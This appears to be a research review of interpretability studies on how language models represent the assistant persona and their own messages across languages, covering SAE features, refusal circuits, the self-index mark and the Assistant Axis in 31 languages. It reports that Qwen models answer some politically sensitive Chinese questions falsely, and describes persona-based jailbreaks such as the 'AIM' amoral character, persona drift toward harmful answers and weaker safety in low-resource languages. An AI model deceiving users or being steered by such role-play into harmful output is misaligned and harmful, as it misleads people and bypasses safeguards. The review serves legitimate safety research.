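Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, found that changing a fact in English usually doesn't change it in Chinese, though it should if the model shares facts between the two languages. They studied knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer to a question. Their test has 1,010 facts, many from Chinese history and literature, written first in Chinese and then matched with English versions. Each fact is paired with a false answer that the edit is meant to produce, such as that industrial manufacturing was the main economic form of medieval Europe.

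Researchers made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with a method called MEMIT. After edits in Chinese, the model's accuracy on the new answers was 63% in Chinese and 20% in English. After edits in English, it was 75% in English and 44% in Chinese.

The 44% probably overstates the transfer, because Hu and colleagues score answers token by token, so a model can get part of an answer right without having adopted it. A second method, PMET, scored 42–43% in Chinese and about 20% in English on the same model, whichever language the researchers edited. The model would probably score about the same if the edits had no effect. By that standard, almost nothing carried over in either direction.

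The researchers also compared how the edits changed the weights at layer 12. The changes for Chinese and English were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.04. Editing both languages together produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes (cosine similarity above 0.97).

This result shows that something added to a model in one language can fail to work in another, but it doesn't show that the model had stored the original facts separately for each language. An edit changes what the weights do with the activations that a particular question produces. If the Chinese question produces different activations at the edited layer, it may not trigger the English edit, even if both questions would activate the same features later. Hu and colleagues tested only two languages and one family of editing methods, and compared the weight changes at a single layer of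 one model. Ordinary training changes many layers over many examples, so its effects may carry over to other languages more than an edit's do.

### What an English-trained SAE can miss

Many public SAEs were trained on mostly English text. Like the SAEs that Brinkmann and colleagues trained, they may lack features particular to other languages, which can exaggerate how much languages share. But if an SAE learned a shared concept only from English examples, its feature may not respond to the same concept in Turkish, and the languages will look less alike than they are. Schut and colleagues avoided ready-made SAEs because of this bias toward English.

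In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the SAEs' training language by training two sets of SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set learned from English Wikipedia and the other from equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, with the same design, number of training steps and other settings. To steer a model's output into a given language, the researchers used the average of the SAE features on text in that language minus the average for the other languages.

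Training SAEs on multilingual rather than English data helped more on Gemma than on Llama. On Gemma, the multilingual SAEs did better on every measure in both translation and summarisation, producing the intended language more reliably and text closer in meaning to the reference. On Llama, they improved text quality slightly but were only about as good as the English SAEs at producing the intended language.

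The researchers also examined LLaMA-Scope, a widely used public set of SAEs for the same Llama model. At every layer, its features separated the languages less well than the raw residual stream did, so the SAEs had lost information present in the model. Steering with them had almost no benefit. The researchers attribute this to both mostly English training data and the SAEs' design, but their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

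Changing a few language-specific SAE features may not change a model's output language, even when the SAE is accurate. The SAEs that Qian and Scherrer used for Gemma reproduced activations with an error of 4–10% of the activation's length. When they changed the few features they had confirmed by hand as language-specific, only 0–5% of outputs were in English, the same as with no change. Most of their interventions on the whole activation switched 76–97% of outputs to English. They did not run the SAE test on Llama because the error there was too large, at 45–74%. Andrylie and colleagues did change the output language with SAE features, but they altered many features across all layers and tokens. The absence of an assistant feature from an SAE would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks one.

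### Two predictions for the assistant

The examples developers use to train a model as an assistant are often less multilingual than its earlier training data. If most of those examples are in English, there are two plausible accounts of what the model learns.

A model may learn an abstract assistant feature that works in every language. It already has features for many concepts that are shared across languages, so training might only need to connect the ones for helpfulness, expertise and AI systems to the assistant's turn. Bayazit and colleagues provide some indirect support. They expected training on instructions to move models' activations towards English, but found little consistent change. They measured only which language the activations resembled, so the assistant persona could still have changed.

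Alternatively, the model could come to rely on features that are active only in English text. In English examples, "the assistant is answering" and "the assistant is answering in English" are always both true, so the model can't learn the difference from those examples. If it relied on English-only features, the persona would be weaker in other languages, much as the edits in *CLM-Bench* failed to carry over.

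If the assistant feature is abstract, assistant directions from different languages should be nearly as similar as two estimates from the same language, and the English direction should steer a Swahili answer about as well as the Swahili direction does. If the feature is bound to English, the similarity should be clearly lower, and probably lowest for the languages with the least training text. Both could be partly true, since a model can have a shared feature but fail to activate it fully, as Harrasse and colleagues found with the Arabic word for "men". In that case the directions would be parallel, but the model's default state would be closer to role-playing in Swahili than in English.

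## Features for the assistant and for the model's own messages

Researchers have to identify how a model represents the assistant before they can test whether that representation is abstract or tied to English. Most experiments that try to identify it used only English text, so they are useful for deciding what to look for in other languages but are weaker evidence of how models represent the assistant in those languages.

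### Features that respond to questions about the model

Templeton and colleagues found some of the first candidates in 2024, using SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Several features activated on a wide range of prompts in the Human/Assistant format, in which Anthropic's models receive conversations. The SAEs had not seen text in that format during training, so these features must also be active in ordinary writing. One responded to chatbots, including people's exchanges with Alexa. Another activated especially reliably on Human/Assistant prompts. In ordinary text, it responded to dialogue and the idea of an assistant, for example in lines spoken by a host, a secretary or a computer-game character.

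The researchers suspected that this second feature was important to Sonnet's persona, so they set it to minus two times its maximum activation. When they asked the unmodified model who it was, it said it was an AI created by Anthropic. With the feature suppressed, it answered, "I am a person who is here to help you." The model no longer called itself an AI but still offered to help, so the feature may support only part of the persona. This is one example, and the setting is unnatural because an SAE feature is never negative in normal use. The researchers describe the feature's role as speculation.

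They also asked Sonnet four questions about itself, including "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", and discarded any feature that was also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, ghosts and souls, self-aware AI that threatens humanity, being trapped, and employees doing a service job. One feature responded to people saying they are fine without meaning it, and another to first-person words such as "I" and "me".

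Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into this list. A feature for dangerous AI doesn't show that the model has malicious goals, and a feature for consciousness doesn't show that it is conscious. The model might activate a feature for emotions because it is about to say that it has none. The list shows which concepts are active when the model answers, but not how it uses them.

All the questions they show are in English. Many features in these SAEs respond to the same concept in several languages, and the features for robots and ghosts could well do so too. But asking the same question in Chinese might still activate a different set of these multilingual features, especially if Chinese writing about AI draws on different stories.

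Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, searched for assistant features more systematically in Gemma 3 4B. They used 42,500 English prompts, most of them emotional. The model answered some as itself, and in others it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, or wrote a story. The researchers collected SAE features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of 34. They kept those that were active often enough, differed between the settings and, where they could test this, stayed active after rewording the instructions. This left 108 to 225 features per layer. They then steered with each feature on 12 test prompts, and a second language model described the effect.

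Fifteen features made other speakers more like the assistant. Four of the eight in layer 9 made the model step out of a role or story and comment on the task, for example by describing how it would play the character. Others in that layer made characters describe themselves as artificial. In layer 17, most of the five features added habits such as offering help or comforting the user. The two in layer 22 were narrower, and one represented Gemma as a language model developed by Google. Steering with 50 random directions per layer produced no assistant-like effects.

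This model represents the assistant with several features at different layers. Some could be shared across languages and others not, so comparing languages at one layer might miss a difference at another.

The features also remained active when the model played a character. The feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four characters. In stories, nearly all the features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. Gemma also writes stories in the assistant's turn, so these features must depend on more than whose turn it is. They seem to be active when the model speaks to the user, whether or not it is in character. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They list their use of English-only prompts as a limitation.

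### How the assistant role leads to "I can't answer"

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects the assistant role to admitting that it doesn't know something. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the Human/Assistant format, the model guessed pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the assistant apologised and said it could find no record of him.

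The researchers drew an attribution graph for the first token of the apology. Features that are active on almost any Human/Assistant prompt activated a group of "can't answer" features, which respond when the assistant lacks information or questions something the user has assumed. Declining to answer therefore seems to be the assistant's default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the "can't answer" group further.

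When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activated features for known people and known answers. These features suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

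The circuit can also explain some false answers. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model declined to answer.

These prompts were in English, but the circuit suggests how a weaker assistant representation could change behavior in another language. In an invented example, the model declines to answer when the "can't answer" features reach 4. The assistant features contribute 3 and an unfamiliar name such as Batkin adds 2, so the total is 5 and the model declines. If the assistant features contributed only 1 in Swahili, the total would be 3 and the model would guess, even though the unfamiliar name still added 2.

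The closest multilingual evidence comes from *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect questions with a false premise, such as one asking when Google released ChatGPT. The classifiers used models' activations at the last token of each question, and the questions were in eight languages. In the layer of Qwen2.5 7B where the classifiers transferred best, one trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% in Khmer, the language with the worst transfer. Guessing would give about 50%. A linear map that aligned the activations of two languages removed most of the gap, so differences in how the languages' activations are arranged caused much of it.

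The model's answers differed much more between languages. It handled 31% of the false-premise questions correctly in English, 8% in Khmer and less than 1% in Lao. When the researchers told it the premise might be false, these figures rose to 42%, 12% and 2%. The model therefore has some information about false premises that it doesn't use when it answers, though part of the gap must come from its weaker Khmer and Lao. The classifiers don't show whether the "can't answer" features are the same in each language, or whether the assistant role activates them equally strongly.

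Lindsey and colleagues also found, in a result that matters for other languages, that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. By contrast, features for particular dangers, such as hacking, were active mostly in ordinary text and fed into general "harmful request" features that were active mostly in Human/Assistant conversations. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining and that later training connects them to refusal.

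Another, simpler explanation for the shortage of refusal features in those dictionaries is that ordinary text contains few refusals by an AI assistant. Like SAEs trained mostly on English, the dictionaries could miss whatever was rare in their training text. Ordinary text does contain assistants and chatbots, which is why Templeton and colleagues could find an assistant feature without any conversations in the training data. A dictionary trained on few refusals in Swahili could likewise lack the features for refusing in Swahili even if the model has them.

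### How a model marks its own messages

A model may also need a much simpler representation, called the self-index, that records which messages are its own, whatever they are about. Here, any text in the assistant's role counts as the model's own. Li and colleagues looked for the self-index by changing only the role of a text. They used 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens each, with no "I" or "you" and no mention of a role.

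They describe the activation at a given layer and token, for a message in role r, as

h(r) ≈ c + 1[r = A] u + ε(r)

The vector c represents the content of the text and whatever else the model is computing. The term 1[r = A] is 1 if the role is Assistant and 0 otherwise, so the mark u is added only to the model's own messages. Any other effect of the role is in ε. If u is large compared with ε, the User and System versions of a text should be close together and the Assistant version should be further away. Li and colleagues measured this with the ratio

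R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

where D_US is the distance between the User and System versions, and the other two are the distances from the Assistant version to each of them. If the User and System versions are 2 apart and the Assistant version is 8 from both, R_A is 0.25. The same ratio calculated for the User version is 8 / ((8 + 2) / 2), or 1.6. A layer carries the mark if the Assistant's ratio is the lowest of the three for at least 80% of the test texts.

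Thirteen of 25 open models from 14 developers had the mark in at least one layer beyond the first third of the network. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had it in all 64 layers. The mark also lasted through the message. The difference between the Assistant version and the others was as large in the last third of the text as in the first third, while the difference between the User and System versions fell by half.

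A model can have the mark without being able to report it. The researchers asked each model who wrote the message before the question, with the options "you", the user and the system. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message was its own, and 0.07 or less when it was a User or System message. Seven of the 25 models recognised their own messages, and all seven had the mark. Six others had the mark but didn't recognise their messages, and the remaining twelve neither had the mark nor recognised their messages. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among the thirteen models with the mark would be only 0.004.

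The standard for recognition was low, because a model only had to answer "you" 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for the others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and none of the others. LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, answering "you" for 17% of its own messages and 5% of the others.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the models that recognised their own messages. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which the Assistant and User versions of a text differed most. When they replaced the values along these directions in the model's own message with those from the User version, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in every model. For Qwen3.8-27B, answering without written reasoning, the rate fell from 0.80 to about its rate for User messages, 0.04.

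The opposite edit made the models claim User messages as their own, but less consistently. It raised the rate of "you" by 65% of the gap between the two kinds of message in Qwen3.8-27B, but by only 9% in Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing eight random directions changed the rate by at most 0.15 in any model. The edited models still gave the last number in the message and multiplied two-digit numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

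The mark also affected behavior when nobody asked about it. In one message of a number-guessing game, the writer said they had chosen the secret number. The model had to work out from the message's role whether to guess or wait for a guess. Under one version of the rules, gpt-oss-120b always waited when the message was its own, but never did after the researchers removed the mark. The same edit had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, although adding the mark to a User message changed the model's role in the game up to a quarter of the time. No edit changed a model's role in the direction opposite to the one predicted.

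This study did not rely on English alone. Models from Chinese developers received the texts in Chinese and the others received them in English, so the figure of 0.77 for Qwen3.8-27B is a result in Chinese. Sorting the 25 models by language gives similar results in both groups:

| Language of the texts | Models tested | Had the mark | Also recognised their own messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15 | 7 | 4 |
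| English | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The mark is therefore not limited to English text. But the main experiment tested each model in only one language, so it can't show whether a model that reads both English and Chinese uses the same mark for both.

### Why the mark could be the same in every language

It plausibly should be, given how chat models work, but none of these studies tests that inference.

The chat template marks the role of each message and ends the prompt with the header of the assistant's turn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this header leads the model to write a reply. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that the template's tokens vary widely between model families. A single model, however, normally receives the same template tokens whether the user writes in English or Swahili, even if the tokenizer splits the Swahili words into unfamiliar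 fragments.

Training on English conversations should also be less of a problem for the role than for the persona. The user and the assistant both write in English in those conversations, so a model has to use the header, not the language, to tell whose message it is reading. The simplest rule that fits the examples is to mark whatever follows the assistant's header, and that rule works in any language. A model could still learn to mark text only when it follows the header and is in English, because that rule fits the English examples equally well.

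Some of Li and colleagues' results fit this argument. When they edited the mark at different tokens in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, they found that the models read it mainly from the template tokens that close a message. Those tokens would be the same in a Swahili conversation.

However, the same header token can have different activations in different conversations, because attention brings in information from the messages before it. For example, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the tokens of the assistant's header carry strong signals about whether a conversation is harmful. If a model understands Swahili less well than English, its activations at the header could differ between the two languages, including in how they represent the role.

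A template is also not enough to produce the mark, since all 25 models had a template and 12 of them lacked the mark even in the language Li and colleagues tested them in. Qwen3.6-27B lacks the mark but has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B, which has it, so the difference probably comes from training.

Small details of the template can matter too. The template for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before the assistant's earlier messages. Removing it lowered the model's probability of answering "you" without reasoning from 0.79 to 0.10. Microsoft's phi-4 and IBM's Granite-4.1-30B had the mark without any such formatting.

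The most serious objection is that models don't rely only on the template. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker more by a text's style than by its role tags. Li and colleagues used the same neutral texts in every role, so style could not affect their results. But in a real conversation, a model that has learned the assistant's style mostly from English might recognise its own replies less clearly in Swahili.

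An experiment to settle this would repeat the self-index study on one model in several languages. Li and colleagues already have their texts in Chinese and English, and translators could add languages with less text online, such as Swahili. For each language, researchers would subtract the User activations from the Assistant activations for the same text. According to the equation, this leaves

h(A) − h(U) = u + ε(A) − ε(U)

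The content c and most of the effect of the language cancel out. The average of these differences estimates the mark in that language. If English and Swahili share the mark, their estimates should be almost as similar as two estimates from separate halves of the Swahili texts.

The researchers would then try to add the mark to a User message in Swahili, using in turn directions found in English, directions found in Swahili and random directions. If the English directions made the model say it had written the message about as often as the Swahili ones did, and the random ones did not, the model would be using much the same mark in both languages. The researchers would need to ask the model in both English and Swahili who wrote the message, in case it had the mark but misunderstood the question. Even a clear positive result would apply only to the assistant's role, and its character could still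 vary between languages.

### Why "I" is a poor place to compare languages

In English, the word "I" is a convenient place to look for a model's representation of itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues drew their refusal graphs by tracing back from the token "I". They used one of these graphs to explain why the model would not write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Templeton and colleagues also used a prompt that ended with "I", and traced the next word, "cannot", to a general feature for harm.

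Many languages have no equivalent token at that point. A refusal in Spanish can begin "Lo siento, no puedo", where the verb endings mark the subject as "I" without the pronoun "yo". Chinese and Japanese also often omit the pronoun, and their verbs don't show who the subject is. Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, give the example "要走了", which can mean "I am leaving" although it has no word for "I". They cite an analysis of a large set of dialogues in which Chinese speakers left out about 26% of the pronouns in the English versions. That figure covers all pronouns, so the rate for "I" alone could differ.

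Researchers could limit the comparison to Chinese sentences that contain "我", the word for "I", but those sentences may be unusual. A speaker might include the pronoun for emphasis or contrast, or a translator might have copied it from English.

Tracing from the first token of the reply doesn't solve the problem either, because that token has a different function in each language. In English, "I" can begin "I apologize" or "I can help", while "Lo siento" is already an apology. Graphs traced from "I" and "Lo" would therefore partly explain different choices.

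Some features for "I" are also tied to the English word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes one that activates on "I" in phrases such as "I need to" and "I should", where a writer is planning an answer. If this feature were inactive in a Chinese reply with no pronoun, that would be weak evidence about whether the model represents itself as the speaker.

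Researchers also can't rely on a language model to find dropped pronouns. Li, Chen and He tested seven models on 172 Chinese documents with 3,607 dropped pronouns. The best model scored 38 out of 100 at locating them, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. In a sample of translations into English, the models handled between 35% and 44% of the dropped pronouns correctly. These tasks are difficult even for linguists, so a model could fail them and still follow who is speaking in an ordinary conversation.

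A fair comparison would instead use tokens that exist in every language. Danilov and colleagues offer a useful example, because they recorded features at the words "you" and "I" separately from features at the five template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Researchers could read the features at those five tokens in the same way in any language, before the model writes anything.

To study refusals, researchers could start a graph from the difference in score between a refusing and a complying opening in each language, such as "Lo siento" ("I'm sorry") and "Claro" ("of course") in Spanish. They could also compare Chinese replies with and without "我" ("I") to see how much the pronoun itself changes the activations.

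Template tokens are a good place to measure the role, but the assistant's character may become clear only as it writes. Researchers can measure that character by averaging activations over the whole reply, so that the result doesn't depend on any one word. Yoo and colleagues did this when they measured the Assistant Axis in 31 languages.

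## The assistant persona direction compared in 31 languages

The most direct evidence on whether the assistant's character is the same in every language comes from the Assistant Axis, the direction from a model's average role-playing state to its default state. Lu and colleagues introduced the axis in January 2026 and studied it only in English. In November, Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each of 31 languages. The axes differed, and those for languages with little text online were least like the English one.

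### What the axis predicts in English

Lu and colleagues worked with three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They applied principal component analysis to the average activations for their 275 roles to find the directions along which the roles vary most.

The first of these directions had characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan at one end, and a reviewer, an evaluator and a consultant at the other. The roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models. The default state was almost at the consultant's end, while on the other leading directions it was in the middle. So the main way characters differ from one another is also the way they differ from the assistant. The Assistant Axis comes from a simpler subtraction, but its cosine similarity with this first direction was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

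The axis seems to form partly before assistant training. The researchers steered two base models, which had no such training, towards the assistant pole and asked them to complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models more often described the work of therapists or consultants and less often a religious purpose. This suggests that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that later training adds other associations, such as being an AI. A model would have fewer such characters to learn from in a language with little text.

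In English, the axis tracks what the researchers call persona drift. They had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The answers stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved towards the role-playing end when it resembled therapy or turned to philosophical questions about AI.

Drift matters because it is correlated with harmful answers. The researchers had a model answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then made a harmful request in the next message. The further the first answer was from the assistant pole, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlation is moderate partly because the axis measures how far a model has moved from its default, not which role it has taken on. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the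 demon gave more harmful answers.

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes an activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position along it that capping allows. Suppose τ is 6. An activation at position 8 stays the same, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. For an activation at position 4, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves it up to 6. Capping activations in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen3 32B's 64 layers reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training by giving it a harmful character to play) by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of general ability did not get worse.

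### Building the axis in other languages

Yoo and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-32B because it supports more than 100 languages. They randomly selected 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The roles include an alien, a doctor, a prisoner and a writer, and the questions cover topics such as maintaining friendships and preparing for pandemics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated each text into all 30 other languages in a single call. The researchers hoped this would keep the translations consistent, but no native speakers checked them.

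For each language ℓ, the axis is

a(ℓ) = d(ℓ) − r(ℓ)

where d(ℓ) is the mean default activation in that language, with no system prompt, and r(ℓ) is the mean of the role vectors, built only from answers that a judge model rated as fully role-playing. The researchers compared three properties of each language with English:

- direction: the cosine similarity of a(ℓ) and a(English)
- length: ‖a(ℓ)‖, the distance between the default and role-playing states
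- default position: d(ℓ) · v − τ, where v is the English axis scaled to length one and τ is the English threshold for capping

They measured direction and length at layer 32, halfway through the network, and averaged the default position over the layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. They estimated each language's resource level from its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. High-resource languages have more than 1% of the pages, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

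Using fewer roles and questions changed the English axis very little. The axis from this smaller set had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, about the same as the 0.969 between two separate English runs.

### How much the axes differ

Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Even the Spanish axis was less similar to the English axis than the axes from two English runs were to each other. The squared cosine is the fraction of an axis's squared length that lies along the English axis, about 83% for Spanish and 14% for Swahili.

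The similarity increased with a language's share of web pages (correlation 0.774). So did the length of the axis (0.904), which means the default and role-playing states are closer together in languages with less text. The correlation for the default position was 0.831. These results fit the prediction for an assistant partly tied to English.

The exact cosines depend on how researchers extract the direction. Yoo and colleagues also tried a method from earlier work on character traits, which contrasts the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis. The resulting "persona vectors" were more alike across languages, but the order was the same:

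| Resource level | Languages | Mean cosine with English, Assistant Axis | Mean cosine with English, persona vector | Length of persona vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 17.47 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 13.12 |
| Low | 9 | 0.577 | 0.713 | 8.85 |

At every layer, high-resource languages were the most similar to English and low-resource languages the least, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the pattern either. The gap did narrow towards the end of the network.

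The researchers repeated the main measurements in two other models. The table gives the correlation of each property with web share:

| Model | Direction | Length | Default position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.657 |

The pattern is about as strong in Gemma, which Google trained mainly on English, as in Qwen. It is clearly weaker in Llama, where a language's web share only roughly predicts its axis. Most of the detailed analysis covers only Qwen.

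Some of the difference between languages must be noise, and there is more of it in Swahili, where two separate runs had a cosine of 0.886. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each measured axis is the true axis plus random noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to both true axes and to the noise in any other run. The measured cosine is then the true cosine multiplied by the square root of each language's agreement with itself. Dividing by that factor removes the effect of the noise:

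0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Random noise therefore explains very little of the gap between Swahili and English. The calculation doesn't correct for translation errors, because a misleading Swahili prompt for "prisoner" would have shifted both Swahili runs in the same way.

### Why an English cap would change every other language

Of the 31 languages, only English had a default state above the English threshold for capping. A cap that leaves the average English answer unchanged would therefore push ordinary answers in the other 30 languages towards the English assistant pole, most strongly in the languages with the least text.

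The count of 30 out of 30 is weak evidence of a large shift, because even a small shift from English would put a language below the cap. Lu and colleagues found that the best threshold was close to the position of the average assistant answer, so the English default state is only slightly above it. The steady decline with web share is more informative. Yoo and colleagues compared average positions, while capping acts on each token, so it probably changes some tokens of ordinary English answers too. They did not test whether applying the English cap in other languages made the answers better or worse.

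A language with less text can have a low position on the English axis without having a weaker assistant, because the model's activations are smaller overall in such languages. Yoo and colleagues adjusted the length of the axes for this but not the default positions.

The researchers think the model's default state in a low-resource language is already closer to role-playing, so a jailbreak has to move the model less. They tested this with a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character called AIM. For each language, they measured how far the fully harmful answers were from the default state along the English axis, as a fraction of the typical activation size. The distance was 0.080 in high-resource languages, 0.072 in medium-resource ones and 0.057 in low-resource ones.

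These averages come from only eight languages, and the uncertainty ranges for the high- and low-resource groups overlap slightly. The result could also arise because all of a model's states are closer together in low-resource languages. Harmful answers would then be closer to the default state even if the assistant were no easier to dislodge.

### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web pages in the study, but its axis had a cosine of 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its mean cosine with the other 29 non-English axes was even lower, at 0.509, while those 29 had a mean of 0.785 with one another.

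The model seems to separate the assistant from other characters very clearly in Chinese, but along a different direction. The Chinese axis was the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English, and the default state in Chinese was closer to the English assistant pole than in any other non-English language. The AIM jailbreak produced fully harmful answers in the eight other languages but none in Chinese. A weak or poorly learned persona would not produce these results.

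Yoo and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Alibaba probably trained Qwen on more Chinese text than the web share suggests, and Qwen3 models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese, or answer them falsely, even when they have learned the facts. Training on these topics could have added a rule-following component to the Chinese persona. As support, the researchers note that "adherence" is among the words the Chinese axis promotes most.

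That is weak evidence, because two other words near the top of the list are sexual terms in German and Spanish. A comparison with Gemma and Llama would be a better test, since their developers had no reason to train them on Chinese political restrictions. If Chinese were just as unusual in those models, the cause would more likely be the language or the translations than Alibaba's training.

Excluding Chinese, the other 29 languages had a mean cosine of about 0.75 with English, slightly lower than the 0.785 they had with one another, so their axes are not centered on English. One possible reason is that the same translator wrote the prompts in every language except English and may have given them a common style.

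### What the axes have in common

To see what the axes represent, Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to break each one down into a small number of word directions. The lens estimates how a push in a given direction at a middle layer would change the words the model is likely to produce, on average over many texts.

The first word chosen was "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four. Only Chinese had no word of this kind. When the researchers ranked every word by how strongly the axis promotes it, "assistance" was among the top ten in 21 of the 31 languages and "support" in 17. At the role-playing end, the Chinese word for "eternal" appeared in 27.

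The axes therefore have much in common, even in languages where the cosine with English is low. But the shared part may not represent an assistant, since "recommendations" and "policies" would also fit a direction that separates practical, expository writing from literary writing. The ranked lists were also noisy. German erotic vocabulary appeared at the role-playing end in most languages, and in Swahili and Burmese the most strongly promoted token was not a readable word. The logit lens, which omits the Jacobian lens's estimate of what later layers do, gave no interpretable results in any language.

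SAE features give a similar impression. For each language, the researchers listed the ten features whose directions were most similar to the assistant end of the axis. A feature for explaining what something is or how it works appeared on the lists for 28 languages, and one for technical or academic concepts appeared on 24. On the lists for the role-playing end, a feature for poetic, emotional language appeared for 24 languages.

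One feature is especially relevant to how a model represents itself. It responds to personal references such as "I", "you", "we" and "their", and it was among the top ten in 17 of the 31 languages. This is some evidence that the axes share a feature for speaking as someone to someone, but it is far from showing that they share one for "I, the assistant", because the feature also responds to words for other people. The feature's label also may not describe what it does in Tamil or Korean, because a language model wrote the label from examples in the Pile, a collection of mostly English text.

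The axis is distinct from the assistant persona itself. Danilov and colleagues built a similar direction in Gemma 3 4B but used it only as a measuring scale and "not as a canonical or unique Assistant-persona direction". Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that a single straight direction captures the whole persona. Two languages could share the features that make up the assistant and still have different axes, for example because role-playing looks different in each.

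### Do other differences between languages explain the pattern?

Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model "does not carry a single assistant representation across languages". However, web share could be a proxy for a less interesting factor, and they tested several possibilities in Qwen.

The first is similarity to English. Many of English's European relatives have a lot of text online, so the researchers measured how much each language's basic vocabulary differs from English. Once they took web share into account, this difference no longer predicted the cosine.

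Tokenisation is a more serious concern, because averaging over many word fragments with little meaning could make an axis shorter and less like the English one. The number of tokens per character correlated with the cosine at −0.875, more strongly than web share did at 0.774. In a regression that included both, each still predicted the cosine to a similar degree, but only web share predicted length. Tokenisation may therefore account for a substantial part of the differences in direction.

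Activation size explains some of the differences in axis length. The average activation size ranged from 123.2 in Greek to 183.8 in Chinese and tended to be larger in languages with more text. Dividing each axis's length by the average activation size for its language lowered the correlation with web share from 0.904 to 0.820.

Longer answers could also have distorted the averages, so the researchers cut every answer to its first 96 tokens. The correlations for the default state were almost the same as before. This test is only partial because it didn't cover the axis, which also depends on the role-playing answers.

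Before any subtraction, the default state was also more similar to its English counterpart in languages with a larger web share, with a correlation of 0.865. The researchers present this as evidence that the assistant itself varies across languages, not just the role-playing. But an average activation contains everything about the text, including its language, vocabulary and script. The subtraction in the Assistant Axis removes much of that information, but the default state still contains it. A general difference between languages would therefore be enough to produce this correlation.

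### Fewer answers in character

The model also played its roles much less often in languages with little text. The judge rated 82.4% of answers as fully role-playing in high-resource languages, 68.4% in medium-resource languages and 37.9% in low-resource ones, so the researchers built the low-resource axes from about half as many role vectors.

Repeating the analysis with every answer included, whatever the judge's rating, left the correlations with web share practically unchanged, at 0.774 for direction and 0.908 for length. This rules out the number of role vectors as the explanation, but including answers that ignore the role can make the axis too short. In a hypothetical case, the model ignores its role in six answers out of ten and answers as the assistant. The average "role-playing" state then lies only 40% of the way from the default state to real role-playing, so the axis has the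 right direction but only 40% of the right length.

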